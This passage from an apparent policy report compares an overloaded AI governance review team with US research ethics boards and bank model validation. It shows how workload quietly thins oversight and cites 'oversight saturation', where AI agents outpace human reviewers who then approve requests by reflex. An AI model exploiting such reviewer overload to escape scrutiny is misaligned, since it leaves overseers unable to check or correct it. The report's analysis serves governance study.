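| Rarer re-reviews | Every 4 years, up from every 2 | Every 10 years | Never, except after a material change |
| Fewer systems in scope | 100 of 400 systems in use get no re-review | 200 of 500 | 300 of 600 |

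Suppose the team does its re-reviews first and no system goes live without approval. In year three, re-reviews take 4,000 hours, and the remaining 2,000 are enough to approve 67 of the 100 new systems. In year four, the team has more systems to re-review and can approve only 44 new ones. At that pace, a system joining the queue at the end of year four would wait two years. The actual wait would be longer, because the pace falls as more systems come into use. Once 600 are in use, re-reviews take all 6,000 hours and the team can approve nothing new.

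Governance has then stopped adoption, which is safe but hard for a business to sustain. Managers will ask for exceptions of the kind US bank regulators allow for urgent needs, and each exception lets a system go live while it is still waiting for review. Naito reaches a similar result for institutions that cap the hours they spend on review. When demand grows at a compound rate, the backlog can stay bounded only if the share of cases admitted for review falls towards zero.

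Cutting first reviews from 30 hours to 20 saves 1,000 hours, and a reviewer still signs off on every system. Research on patent examiners, cited by Naito, provides some evidence of how shorter reviews affect quality. When examiners were promoted, they got fewer hours per application. They then searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were on average less likely to be valid.

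Bartolucci and Vivo show why a sensible, conscientious reviewer might behave like this. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the work waiting behind it, so checking causes more delay when the team is busier. In their model, the reviewer skips any draft whose chance of containing an error is below a threshold. That threshold equals the loss from delay divided by the product of the loss from a missed error and the reviewer's skill at finding errors. In one of their calculations, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from about 11 percent to 33 percent. The reviewer then skips drafts with a 25 percent chance of an error that they would have checked before. This happens when the team is only 62 percent busy, so moderate utilisation does not prove that a firm's reviews are thorough.

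**Rarer re-reviews.** Cutting the yearly hours per system from 10 to 7.5 also saves 1,000 hours. If the firm keeps its checks on material changes as they are, it has to schedule re-reviews every four years instead of every two. This is probably the easiest cut to make, since nobody is waiting for a re-review and delaying one has no immediate effect on the system. It is also the cut that lets small changes build up unnoticed, because each vendor update in a series may fall short of the firm's definition of a material change.

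The firm could review fewer systems by dropping 100 from re-review, or by exempting 25 new systems and 25 existing ones from review altogether. It could do either without announcing it, by raising the threshold for entering the inventory, moving systems to a lower risk tier, or merging several uses into a single entry. Each of these changes would reduce the workload shown in the spreadsheet.

Some of these cuts may be right. Thirty hours might have been too long for a low-risk tool that drafts internal memos. But overload pushes a firm to cut whether or not the original figure was excessive. In practice, the firm would probably combine several kinds of cuts. Taking four hours off each first review and an hour and a half off each system's yearly checks also saves 1,000 hours, and hardly anyone would notice. To work comfortably, the firm would need to save about 2,000 hours, which would return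 the team to year one's 83 percent workload, because the queue still grows when a team is exactly 100 percent busy.

When reviewers have more work than they can handle, only longer waits appear as a backlog. A firm that instead shortens reviews, repeats them less often or exempts more systems can truthfully report an empty queue. If it has rewritten its rules to match, it can also report healthy utilisation, because utilisation compares capacity with the hours the rules require. A short queue is therefore weak evidence that oversight is keeping pace. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related condition called oversight saturation, in which AI agents produce more than their overseers can examine. Reviewers come to trust the output too readily, or tire of approval requests and grant them by reflex, and this can begin well before any visible failure. To detect thinner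 oversight, a board would need to compare the average hours per first review, the interval between re-reviews and the share of systems exempt from each with figures from earlier years.

### What bends the curve

The example assumes that the hundredth review takes as long as the first, that no system is ever retired, and that each system can be checked separately. None of these assumptions is quite true, and most of them make the firm's workload look heavier than it is.

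Reusing tests saves time when deployments share a model. If half of each year's new systems could rely on earlier tests and needed 15 hours instead of 30, the firm would save 750 hours a year. The load in the example grows by 1,000 hours a year, so this saving would postpone the overload by about nine months. Reuse helps more when it covers re-reviews, because one test of an updated shared model can replace part of the work on every deployment that depends on it. Reducing yearly hours per system from 10 to 6 would slow the load's growth from 1,000 hours a year to 600.

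If reviewers learned to take 10 percent less time each year on both first reviews and re-reviews, the load in the example would peak at about 5,900 hours in years five and six and then decline. On paper, the team of five could just handle that peak, but at 98 percent utilisation it would still have long queues. By year six, a first review would take under 18 hours.

The firm's time sheets would look much the same if the reviewers had learned nothing and were simply skimping on checks. Naito recommends periodic audits with planted errors, which would help distinguish learning from skimping. He also doubts that better AI models make review much faster. A more accurate model may leave fewer errors to find, but reviewers who rarely see an error tend to check less and miss more of the ones that remain. Staff would also still need time to act on the results, and a better model may produce more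 of them.

Retiring old systems changes the outlook more reliably. If systems lasted five years, the number in use would level off at 500 and the review load at 8,000 hours. Eight reviewers could handle that at 83 percent utilisation, a one-time increase of three over today. With a three-year life, six reviewers would be enough. Retirement is the strongest reason to think that oversight can keep pace with steady adoption. But the firm has to switch the old systems off, and if the rate of adoption keeps growing, the number in use never levels off.

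Interactions between systems, by contrast, add to the review work. The insurer's claims assistant may pass its suggested payment to an agent that schedules transfers, and a review of either system alone could miss a fault in the handover. Two hundred systems can form 19,900 pairs, and four hundred can form 79,800. If one pair in a hundred exchanged data and needed an hour's check each year, doubling the number of systems would raise the work from about 200 hours a year to 800. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly describes activity as compounding with the number of agents. The one-in-a-hundred rate is an assumption and may be too high. If each new system connects to only two or three others, however many the firm owns, interactions grow roughly in proportion to the inventory and the formula needs only a few more hours per system.

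### A formal model of the governance gap

The load formula takes adoption as given, but a firm that knew its controls were weak might adopt less. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models that decision for cyber risk. The model starts from a gap between what AI systems can do and what the firm's controls can contain. Choi suggests that capability might get ahead because access controls are expensive to redesign, business units resist restrictions that slow their work, and managers find it difficult to audit the authority they have given to fast-changing systems. When controls lag, a firm can get the most from a more capable system only by giving it wider access to data and more power to act, so a breach does more damage.

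The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI (*α*) and how much to spend on defence (*d*), such as monitoring and incident response. Its profit is

*(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α ÷ (α + d)] × λαθ − d*

where *θ* is the capability of the AI, *μ* is how ready the organisation is to use it, and *λ* is how much damage a breach does given the firm's existing controls. The first two terms are the benefit of AI less the rising cost of reorganising work around it. The bracket is the share of the exposure created by AI that the firm leaves undefended. Multiplying it by the damage, *λαθ*, gives the expected loss.

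Choi first finds that the firm should spend *α*(√(*λθ*) − 1) on defence whenever *λθ* is greater than 1, so defence rises in proportion to deployment and the undefended share stays constant. The load formula has the same proportional relationship, since every system adds its own hours of work. More capable AI also needs more defence per unit of deployment.

If deployment grows while the governance team stays the same size, a larger share of exposure goes undefended. In Choi's illustration for healthcare, deployment and defence are both 1.00 and half of the exposure is undefended. If deployment tripled and defence stayed the same, the undefended share would rise to three-quarters.

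Choi then calculates how much AI the firm should deploy once it has paid for the right amount of defence. This level, *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*), falls as capability *θ* rises while *θ* is less than *λ*. Better AI can therefore lead a firm with a lot to lose to deploy less of it, which Choi calls the deployment paradox. With values of *λ* scaled from IBM's data on the cost of breaches, the best level of deployment in healthcare falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, and recovers to only 1.34 at a capability of 4. In retail, where breaches cost less, it rises throughout. The paradox disappears when the firm invests enough in containment, for example by limiting each system to the data its task requires.

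On this account a well-run firm would never reach year three of the example, because it would slow its adoption first. Choi notes that real firms may not slow down, because a firm whose rivals adopt the more capable system may feel forced to follow, even when doing so lowers its value. Another reason is that the model assumes a firm knows how exposed it is and can buy as much defence as it wants at a constant price, whereas a real governance team may not know how many systems the firm has and may take months to hire a reviewer.

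The model also assumes the gap between capability and controls rather than deriving it. Choi cites surveys in support, including one from the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74 percent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, but acknowledges that the surveys do not show whether more capable systems receive more authority. The model covers a single period, so it cannot show whether the gap widens over time, and its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. It also leaves out AI that helps with monitoring and access control, which could narrow the gap as capability rises.

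## Review before approval in research ethics boards

In the late 1970s the average US research ethics board, or IRB, reviewed 43 proposals a year. By 1995 the average at universities and other major research centres was 214.

Federal rules require a board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. Most members are scientists who work at the institution and serve in addition to their main jobs, while an administrator and support staff handle the paperwork. The rules also sort studies by risk, much as a firm assigns risk tiers to its AI systems. A board may exempt some low-risk work, such as certain surveys, or send it to expedited review, in which the chair or a few experienced members decide without a meeting. Everything else goes to the full board, which must meet with a majority of its members present.

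### Less time per study at busier boards

The most detailed measurements come from Bell, Whiton and Connelly (1998), in *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, sponsored the work. The researchers surveyed people connected with 491 boards, each of which handled more than ten first reviews a year. These boards did about 284,000 reviews over a year that usually began in 1995: 105,000 first reviews, 116,000 continuing reviews of studies already under way, and 63,000 reviews of changes to approved studies. The busiest tenth of boards did 37 percent of the reviews.

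In the quietest tenth of boards, a first review by the full board took an average of 21.3 minutes of meeting time, compared with 3 minutes in the busiest tenth. The busiest boards' 3 minutes was less than the quietest boards spent on an expedited review of a low-risk study. Most of the difference appeared at modest volumes, since boards with 46 to 71 first reviews a year took only 8.2 minutes.

Meeting time excludes the reading and checking people do beforehand. When Bell and colleagues counted all the work by members and staff, a first review took 14.9 hours in the quietest tenth and 7.1 hours in the busiest. Total time therefore fell by about half, while meeting time fell by six-sevenths.

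The 49 busiest boards did about 34.5 times as many first reviews as the 49 quietest, or just over five doublings. The last column of the table shows how much each kind of work grew per doubling, assuming even growth.

| Per board, per year | Quietest tenth | Busiest tenth | Growth per doubling of first reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviews | 20 | 704 | 100% |
| Full-board meetings | 8.6 hours | 50.2 hours | 41% |
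| Chair's work | 61 hours | 378 hours | 43% |
| All members' work | 294 hours | 2,128 hours | 47% |
| Administrator's work | 144 hours | 1,464 hours | 57% |
| Support staff's work | 51 hours | 2,245 hours | 110% |
| Everyone's work on first reviews | 304 hours | 5,000 hours | 73% |

Only the support staff's hours kept pace with volume. Each time the number of first reviews doubled, the members, who judge whether a study's risks are acceptable, worked about 50 percent more hours. Elsewhere in their report, Bell and colleagues give the ratio of first reviews as 21 instead of 34. The pattern is the same with that ratio, as meeting time grows by 49 percent per doubling and total hours on first reviews by 69 percent.

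Bell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that busy boards use their people differently and streamline the process. Support staff can check that a file is complete before a scientist opens it, and a large office can afford specialists in that work. This explanation is probably right but incomplete. A clerk can confirm that a consent form has every required part, but board members have to decide whether a drug's risks are worth taking, and they had less time for that.

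Members at busy boards also divided the work. At the least busy boards, a member took an active part in 88 percent of first reviews, compared with 16 percent at the busiest. Eighty percent of boards assigned one or two people to study each proposal closely and report to the rest. Assigning reviewers halved meeting time at low-volume boards, from about 18 minutes to 9, but made almost no difference at high-volume ones. Across all boards, 36 percent of members said they usually read most proposals in depth before a meeting. Another 13 percent scanned them, and 9 percent looked at them during the meeting.

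Boards created some of their own workload by reviewing research more strictly than federal rules required. In each category of research that the rules allowed them to exempt or expedite, between 25 and 77 percent of boards normally chose a stricter route. High-volume boards that made above-average use of the lighter routes spent 4.9 hours per first review, compared with 8.1 hours at other high-volume boards. A firm with an overloaded AI review team could look for similar savings by checking how many low-risk tools get a full validation that its policy does not require.

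Comparing low-volume boards with high-volume ones does not show how one board's review time changes as its volume grows. High-volume boards also reviewed more clinical and biomedical research, which one would expect to take longer, so a comparison of similar studies might show an even steeper fall in time per study.

Figures from different decades also suggest that boards came to spend less time on each review. A survey for a national commission in the late 1970s found that boards spent almost an hour of meeting time on each proposal. The members of an average board together gave about 760 hours a year, which rose to about 1,050 by 1995. The number of reviews increased fivefold over the same period, though the 1995 count includes exempt studies, which need little or no review. Bell and colleagues caution that differences in method rule out a direct comparison, so these figures are better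 evidence of the direction of change than of its size.

### Two verdicts on the same boards

Bell and colleagues concluded that the system was giving adequate protection at a reasonable cost. Ninety-eight percent of board chairs, 93 percent of members, and 83 percent of the investigators whose studies the boards review agreed that their board protected the rights and welfare of research subjects. Members were almost evenly split between calling the workload appropriate and calling it heavy but manageable. Only 4 percent thought the workload might be harming the quality of review.

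In the same month, June 1998, the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gave a much gloomier assessment in *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), concluding that boards "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". At the sites it studied, first reviews had risen by an average of 42 percent in five years, while staffing and budgets at many boards had stayed the same. Meetings at the large academic centres typically lasted about two and a half hours and covered an average of 18 first reviews, 9 expedited reviews, 43 changes to approved studies and 21 reports of harm to subjects, or less than two minutes an item.

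The two teams collected very different evidence. Bell and colleagues sent questionnaires to chairs, members, administrators, senior officials and investigators, and received 2,106 responses. At least 80 percent of the chairs, administrators and officials replied, but only 53 percent of investigators did. Many of the reported hours are estimates, including 62 percent of the figures members gave for their own time. The findings on protection are mostly opinions, and chairs who say that their board protects people are rating their own work.

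The Inspector General's staff interviewed representatives of about 75 boards, sat in on meetings, accompanied federal inspectors, and visited boards at six academic health centres. Those centres were among the most heavily funded in the country, so the staff saw the system where it was under the greatest strain. They did not audit any board or investigate individual studies, and they said they had not found widespread harm. Two professional associations complained that some of the wording was more alarming than the methods justified. The office softened some of its language but kept its conclusion.

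The two reports agree on the pace of review. Bell and colleagues' average of 3 minutes is consistent with the crowded agendas that the Inspector General's staff saw. The reports disagree about whether that pace left research subjects less safe. Neither team collected evidence on whether busy boards miss dangers that quieter boards catch, which would be needed to settle the question.

Harm counts do not answer the question either. Among boards that learned of any harm to subjects in their own studies, busy boards recorded 9.3 studies with harm per 100 first reviews, compared with 14 at quieter boards. Busy boards may have approved safer studies, or they may have heard about fewer of the harms that occurred.

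A better test would give the same flawed proposals to many boards and compare the flaws each board found. Goldman and Katz did part of this in 1982, when they sent three invented proposals to 22 boards and found substantial inconsistencies in the boards' standards and decisions. The boards knew they were being studied, however, and may have been more careful than usual.

In a 2009 undercover investigation, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, submitted a proposal for a fictitious medical device to three independent boards, and one approved it. Three boards are too few to show whether workload contributed to the mistake, but the test revealed a failure that a satisfaction survey would have missed.

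### What delays approval

It is easier to measure how long ethics review takes than how well it protects participants. In 1995 the median time from submission to final decision was 48 days for a full-board review and 25 for an expedited one. In *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017) examined 807 trials of drugs and medical devices that boards at five University of California campuses received and approved in 2014.

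Approval took longer where each staff member handled more research plans, and less time where more of the staff held a professional certificate in the work. Workload most clearly affected the administrative stage, before a proposal reached the committee. The researchers found no significant effect on the committee's own review time. Hiring more expert reviewers may therefore do little to shorten a queue if the files are waiting for someone to prepare them.

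The evidence on staffing is weaker than the number of trials suggests. Caligiuri and colleagues used only the 205 late-stage trials that ran at several sites for this part of the analysis. Staff ratios vary by campus, so the comparison is between only five offices, and any other difference between the campuses could have produced the same result.

Three of the 15 committees handled 30 percent of the studies but accounted for 82 percent of the unusually long committee reviews. Their median review took 57 days, twice as long as at the others. Caligiuri and colleagues suggest that these committees may have had too many cases per member, that members unfamiliar with a field may have asked for more information, or that some members may have competed to find errors. An average for the whole university would have hidden the problem, and increasing every committee's budget would have sent most of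 the money to committees that needed it less.

Extra reviews by other offices caused some of the longest delays. A trial might also need a biosafety review, a review of its scientific merit, or an analysis of which medical costs it could bill to patients' insurance. At three campuses, 15 percent of trials needed at least three of these extra reviews, and the median approval took 58 days. At the other two, half of the trials needed that many, and the median was 85 days. All five campuses belonged to one university with common policies, so Caligiuri and colleagues think the two groups interpreted those policies differently.

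The insurer's claims assistant could face the same kind of delay. Security, privacy, legal and purchasing staff might each want to examine it, and the total wait depends partly on whether each of them needs to and whether they work at the same time or one after another.

The median approval time fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third during the study, and Caligiuri and colleagues credit the monthly feedback that the offices received. Some of the improvement may be an artefact. The study counted only trials that the boards both received and approved in 2014, so it would have left out a trial that arrived in September and took five months. If the researchers grouped trials by submission date, these omissions would make the later months look faster than they were.

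The study also did not try to measure the quality of reviews. Caligiuri and colleagues acknowledge that a quick analysis of risks and benefits is not necessarily a good one, and that some delays are appropriate because the research plan needs changes. A board could cut 20 days from its median turnaround by becoming more efficient or by reading less carefully.

More staff would presumably reduce the administrative delays, but boards have often not received them. In a survey reported in the trade article *IRB protocols workloads rise in 2012*, 69 percent of respondents said their staffing had not changed and 27 percent said their office had lost staff. US regulations require sufficient staff without specifying a number. In Relias Media's *IRBs say there's too much work, not enough help*, Marjorie Speers, then head of the main body that accredits research protection programmes, defended the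 wording on the grounds that there is no single way to staff a board. Her argument is reasonable, given how much the California committees differed, but the wording leaves an overloaded board with no number to hold its institution to.

### Checking studies after approval

Continuing review is the clearest case of boards cutting back under pressure. Federal rules in the 1990s required boards to review each approved study again at least once a year. Bell and colleagues found that these continuing reviews made up 41 percent of all reviews but took only 13 percent of full-board meeting time. Each took 1.3 hours of work at the busiest boards and 2.8 at the quietest, less than a fifth of the time for a first review.

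A companion report from the HHS Office of Inspector General, also titled *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), describes one board that approved several annual reviews in the last 15 minutes of a two-and-a-half-hour meeting. A board member told the office that he looked through the summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and if nobody had, he generally asked no questions. Boards rarely visited research sites, so they depended on the investigators' own reports.

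Boards also received a lot of information they could not use. Companies running large trials sent them reports of serious, unexpected harms from every site, often without saying how many patients were taking part. One board received about 200 of these reports a month. An official at another board found that none of the 53 reports its members had reviewed over two meetings had led to a change. A firm that sends every alert from its AI tools to a small oversight team could expect a similar result.

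Weak checking matters because studies change after approval. In an earlier inquiry into medical device trials, the Inspector General's staff found cause for concern at 11 of the 20 sites they visited. The problems included a device implanted in three times as many people as the board had approved, and a study that continued for six weeks after the board had suspended it. Board officials called smaller departures of this kind "protocol creep".

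Many board members thought the annual review repeated the first one and achieved little unless a problem had already come to light. Others worried that policing research would damage the trust between boards and scientists, which the Inspector General's staff accepted was a real strength of the system. These are reasonable objections to a yearly form, but weaker ones to visiting a few sites at random, which could find departures from the approved protocol that the investigator had not reported.

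The government eventually dropped the yearly review requirement for many low-risk studies. It did so by revising the Common Rule, the regulations that cover most federally funded research on people. Since the revision took effect in 2019, boards no longer have to repeat their review of studies that qualify for expedited review, or of studies that have reached the stage of analysing data or collecting follow-up results from routine care. A board can still choose to review them, but it has to record its reasons. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own regulations for trials of the drugs and devices it oversees.

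The 1995 figures allow a rough estimate of the time such a change might save. Expedited studies made up about 30 percent of the first reviews that boards did not exempt. If the same share applied to continuing reviews, dropping those for expedited studies would have removed about 35,000 reviews a year. At 1.3 to 2.8 hours each, that would have saved 3 to 6 percent of the 1.67 million hours that everyone connected with the boards spent on board work. The saving may have been smaller, since repeat checks on low-risk studies probably took less time than average, but also dropping continuing reviews of studies at the data-analysis stage would save more.

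The saving is small because ethics boards were already spending so little time on these reviews. Similarly, a firm whose re-reviews have shrunk to a form and a signature will free few hours by formally abolishing them, though its board of directors will get a more accurate picture of what the firm checks. The reform is easier to defend as a way to focus attention on riskier studies, provided that ethics boards actually use the time that way.

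*Profile of Institutional Review Board Characteristics Prior to the 2019 Implementation* (Berry, Khodyakov and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of the attitudes of board chairs and others just before the revised rule took effect. Repeating the survey would show whether those attitudes had changed, but finding out where the saved hours went would require time records like those in the 1998 evaluation.

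### Why nobody knows how well boards work

The Inspector General's staff found in 1998 that boards had little basis for judging their own success. Officials usually believed their board was doing well because no serious problems or complaints had reached them. The office recommended regular evaluations focused on performance.

A quarter of a century later, GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the two responsible federal agencies, the FDA and the HHS Office for Human Research Protections, still had not assessed how effectively the boards protect people or determined the best way to do so. GAO acknowledged that this is difficult because no validated measures exist and boards are only one of several safeguards, alongside investigators, sponsors and others. If a trial harms nobody, it is hard to tell whether it would have been safe without the board.

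Inspections are too rare and too narrow to fill the gap. The Office for Human Research Protections aims for three or four routine inspections a year and oversees boards at 1,641 organisations, so visiting each organisation once would take more than 400 years. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, about one for every eleven boards it oversees. Its inspectors check whether a board follows the regulations and look at no more than three research plans on each visit, so a board that keeps good minutes but has poor judgement could pass.

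GAO also interviewed 11 organisations that run boards, chosen for variety, not to be representative. Nine collected data on their performance, mostly the number of reviews, how long reviews took, user satisfaction, and whether the board had followed the rules. Three tracked unexpected problems, breaches by investigators or complaints from participants. Only one surveyed participants, and it left out those at outside sites whose studies it reviewed.

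These choices are understandable, since turnaround time is already recorded electronically and a participant survey costs money. But as a result, a board can see immediately when it becomes slower and may never find out that it has become less careful. Managers who have only turnaround times will naturally try to improve those.

HHS agreed with GAO's recommendation to examine ways of measuring effectiveness. The planted errors that Naito recommends would be a place to start. A board could record how many its members catch in busy and quiet months. The board would still not know how many people it had protected, but it would have direct evidence on the question on which the two 1998 reports disagreed.

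### How far the comparison with AI review goes

Ethics boards and AI review teams both have queues, and both depend on a few experts whose time is harder to expand than administrative support. Both also work for organisations that want projects approved. At one academic centre the Inspector General's staff visited, research brought in nearly $200 million, about a quarter of the operating budget. A firm's AI reviewers may feel similar pressure when a business unit has already announced a launch date. Increasing use of independent boards may relieve some of the workload, but it creates another conflict of interest because the companies whose studies they review are often their customers.

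Federal rules back an ethics board's approval, whereas an AI deployment often needs approval only under the firm's own policy, which managers can waive much more easily than a regulation. Even with this legal backing, a third of board chairs in 1995 reported at least one case in the past year of an investigator starting a study without approval. Over half of chairs thought ignorance of the requirement was an important reason. Unapproved AI tools are likely to be more common than unapproved studies, because an employee can start using a new tool in minutes.

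An approved study also has boundaries that an AI system may lack. The research plan states how many people can take part and what will happen to them, and the investigator needs permission to change it. Unless the firm writes a limit into the approval, the insurer's claims assistant could go from a hundred claims a week to ten thousand without another review. The firm might even consider that growth a success, although tripling the number of patients in a device trial was a serious breach. A study also ends eventually and comes off the board's list, while useful software can stay in service for years.

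AI reviewers do have a large advantage over ethics boards, which must judge research before it happens, often with no way to test their judgement. The insurer's validators can test the assistant on past claims and repeat the test after an update. They can also check their own work by giving two reviewers the same system and comparing the faults each one finds. These tests take time that an overloaded team may not have, but a firm could use them to learn whether its shorter reviews were missing faults, which US research boards still cannot say about theirs.

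## Which models get checked, and how often, in banks

Bank validators, unlike ethics boards, can check a model's predictions against outcomes. If a model predicts that 2 percent of borrowers will default and 3 percent do, the validators know it was wrong and by how much. Large banks have worked this way for more than a decade, some of them with thousands of models. Surveys of these banks therefore give some idea of how expert teams divide their time when they cannot examine every model closely.

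### From inventory to revalidation

Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate losses on its car loans. The developers enter it in the inventory with its purpose, its data and the name of its owner, the manager responsible for its quality and for getting its faults fixed. The model risk team then assigns it a tier, probably Tier 1, the highest, because the estimate goes into the bank's accounts. In the annual survey of model risk staff by ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, 88 percent of respondents placed models of expected credit losses among their riskiest.

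The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators divide validation into three parts. Validators judge conceptual soundness by studying the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. They might object that the developers used only loans from years of low unemployment. Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what borrowers later did. Ongoing monitoring repeats the comparison after launch, as customers, products and markets change. If the results are poor enough, the bank may adjust the model, rebuild it or add a manual correction to its output.

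Banks then repeat these checks through either a review or a fuller revalidation. In a review, staff assess whether the model still works as intended and whether the last validation still holds. In a revalidation, they run the tests again. A review takes far less work, so a bank can truthfully report that it looks at every model every year while retesting only some of them.

Banks follow this routine largely because of SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third main US bank regulator, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. They asked banks to list their models, have independent experts challenge them, and review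 each one at least once a year.

The guidance spread beyond the banks it was written for. Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025) covers 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, where US regulators have little authority. In Deloitte's earlier surveys, the large majority of such banks used the US definition of a model. In the latest one, 94 percent had a written model risk policy. US banks also came to accept the framework, and the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) argued that it should apply to non-bank firms that use AI in finance. The association said this would build public trust. It would also put its members' competitors under the same burden.

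### How often banks validate

More than three-quarters of ProSight's respondents review their Tier 1 models every year, and about three in four fully and independently validate them at least every two years. More than half review models in every tier annually. About 30 percent do not validate their lowest-risk models on a schedule, but ProSight says in one place that these institutions never validate them and in another that they do so only after a change. Validating after a change is much safer than never validating, provided that somebody reports the changes.

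Deloitte asked banks how often they validate their models. On average, banks validated 39 percent of their models annually, 35 percent every two or three years, and the other 27 percent every five years, only once, or never. Between 8 and 10 percent were never validated.

Based on these shares and intervals, a bank with 365 models, the average for a large bank in Deloitte's survey, would carry out roughly 200 validations a year. About 140 would be of models it validates annually, and only six or seven of models it validates every five years. Checking the five-year group even less often would therefore barely reduce the workload. Moving a quarter of the annual group to a three-year cycle would cut 24 validations a year, about 12 percent of the total.

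Some annual validation may result from a misreading of the OCC's guidance. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that the guidance did not require annual validation. It probably did so because some banks, or some of its own examiners, had been treating the yearly review as a yearly validation.

Banks seem to check models more carefully before launch than afterward. *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), a study of 44 banks by the trade publication Risk.net, found strong validation before deployment but ad hoc handling of later breaches, even at some large lenders. Many of the banks had no documented plan for the failure of a Tier 1 model.

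### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new definition of a model covers only "complex" quantitative methods and no longer includes mathematical theories among those that can make a method a model. It also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and rule-based software that does not rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. A bank that adopts the new definition could immediately shorten its model inventory while still using everything that was on it.

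How closely a bank should check a model now depends mainly on the model's materiality, which the regulators base on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the business depends on the model's output, which a bank can measure by the size of the loan portfolio, for example. Purpose is what the bank uses the output for. Meeting regulatory requirements and managing financial risk count as the most important uses. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial on both counts, it only has to identify the model, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material.

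The new guidance sets no validation interval for any model and does not include the yearly review that regulators asked for in SR 11-7. They write that the timing and frequency of validation depend on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and other practical constraints.

They also state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Rules the agencies adopted in 2021 already ruled out criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, so the change is smaller than it sounds. Examiners can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. But an examiner who finds a neglected inventory would have to show that the neglect was unsafe, which is harder than showing that it departed from SR 26-2.

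An overloaded team could reduce or delay its work in four ways and still follow the guidance. It can use the exception for urgent needs to let a model go live before it is validated. It can test less rigorously where less is at stake, and leave more time between validations. It can also class a model as immaterial, which takes it out of scope, and the bank itself judges which models are material.

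SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, so each bank's own risk management has to decide what controls those systems need. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) concluded that bankers would have to sort out many of their concerns about agents themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that an exclusion from guidance does not relieve banks of the duty to deal with the risk. The regulators' footnote supports Stanley's argument but does not specify any tests or deadlines.

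### Two lists in the same bank

Many banks had begun to separate AI from their other models before the regulators did. In ProSight's 2026 survey, conducted before April, 59 percent of respondents said their institution recorded AI systems in a separate inventory, up from 14 percent in 2025. The share reporting a separate committee or working group responsible for AI policy rose from 4 to 28 percent.

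Banks have good reasons to keep a separate list for AI. A language model that drafts letters to customers does not produce a quantitative estimate, so it never fit well within SR 11-7's definition of a model. An AI list can also record details that a model inventory usually omits, such as which other systems an agent is allowed to access. It matters most whether systems on the AI list get the tests they would have had in the model inventory.

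| How the institution classes an AI system | Never validates it | Validates it at least sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| As a model | 13% | 87% |
| As an entry in a separate AI inventory | 42% | 58% |
| As a tool that is not a model | 60% | 40% |

The table gives ProSight's figures, and the 13 and 58 percent are calculated from them by subtraction. The same system could be validated or not depending on which list someone put it on. Most of the 58 percent who validate systems on the separate list do so only sometimes. Respondents mainly rely on people to catch errors in use. Human review is a control for 71 percent of them, while 10 percent test how often a system invents facts.

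ProSight's published summary does not give the number of respondents, so the margin of error on the 42 percent figure could be wide. It also does not make clear whether the 42 percent is a share of all respondents or only of those with a separate inventory. If the 41 percent who did not report having one could also answer the question, some of them may have chosen "never" because they had nothing on such a list to validate, in which case the real problem would be smaller. The jump from 14 to 59 percent is also large enough to raise doubt about whether similar institutions answered in both years.

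Deloitte's survey appears to support the idea that growth has moved to systems outside the list of models that banks validate. According to its summary, the number of models has stabilised since 2023 at banks of every size, while the share of banks using AI or machine learning rose from 56 to 67 percent.

Deloitte reports in its detailed results that model inventories shrank slightly at small and medium-sized banks but grew a lot at large ones.

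| | Small banks | Medium banks | Large banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet | Under €30 billion | €30–100 billion | Over €100 billion |
| Average number of models listed | 58 | 132 | 365 |
| Change since 2023 | Slight fall | Slight fall | Large rise |
| Validation staff | 93% have ten or fewer | 67% have ten or fewer | 84% have fewer than 100 |
| Have validated a use of generative AI (banks that use AI) | 27% | 13% | 43% |

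Deloitte's averages also exclude six large banks as outliers, each with between 1,205 and 3,774 models. If 365 is the average for the other 25 or so large banks, including the six would double it to about 750, and those six would hold about three-fifths of all the models at large banks. Risk.net found a similar spread among its 44 banks, from functions that manage 25 to 74 models to a US bank of global importance with between 2,500 and 4,999. "Stabilised" therefore describes the banks with shorter lists, which hold a minority of the models.

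The counts are hard to compare. Deloitte warns that one bank may count a whole credit rating system as one model while another counts each default model inside it. The mix of banks in the sample also changed between 2023 and 2025.

Among banks in Deloitte's European survey that use AI or machine learning, 76 percent include it in their model risk framework, and 59 percent label it as AI within their ordinary model inventory. In contrast, the typical institution in ProSight's survey, where respondents described practice under US guidance, keeps AI in a separate inventory. Comparing the two surveys cannot show that any particular bank removed AI from its list of validated models.

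Generative AI is the most likely source of growth that model inventories miss, even in Europe. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that less than 30 percent of European banks have brought generative and agentic AI into their model risk frameworks. An inventory that counts models would also list a language model used by fifty departments only once, so the count could stay stable while deployments grew fiftyfold.

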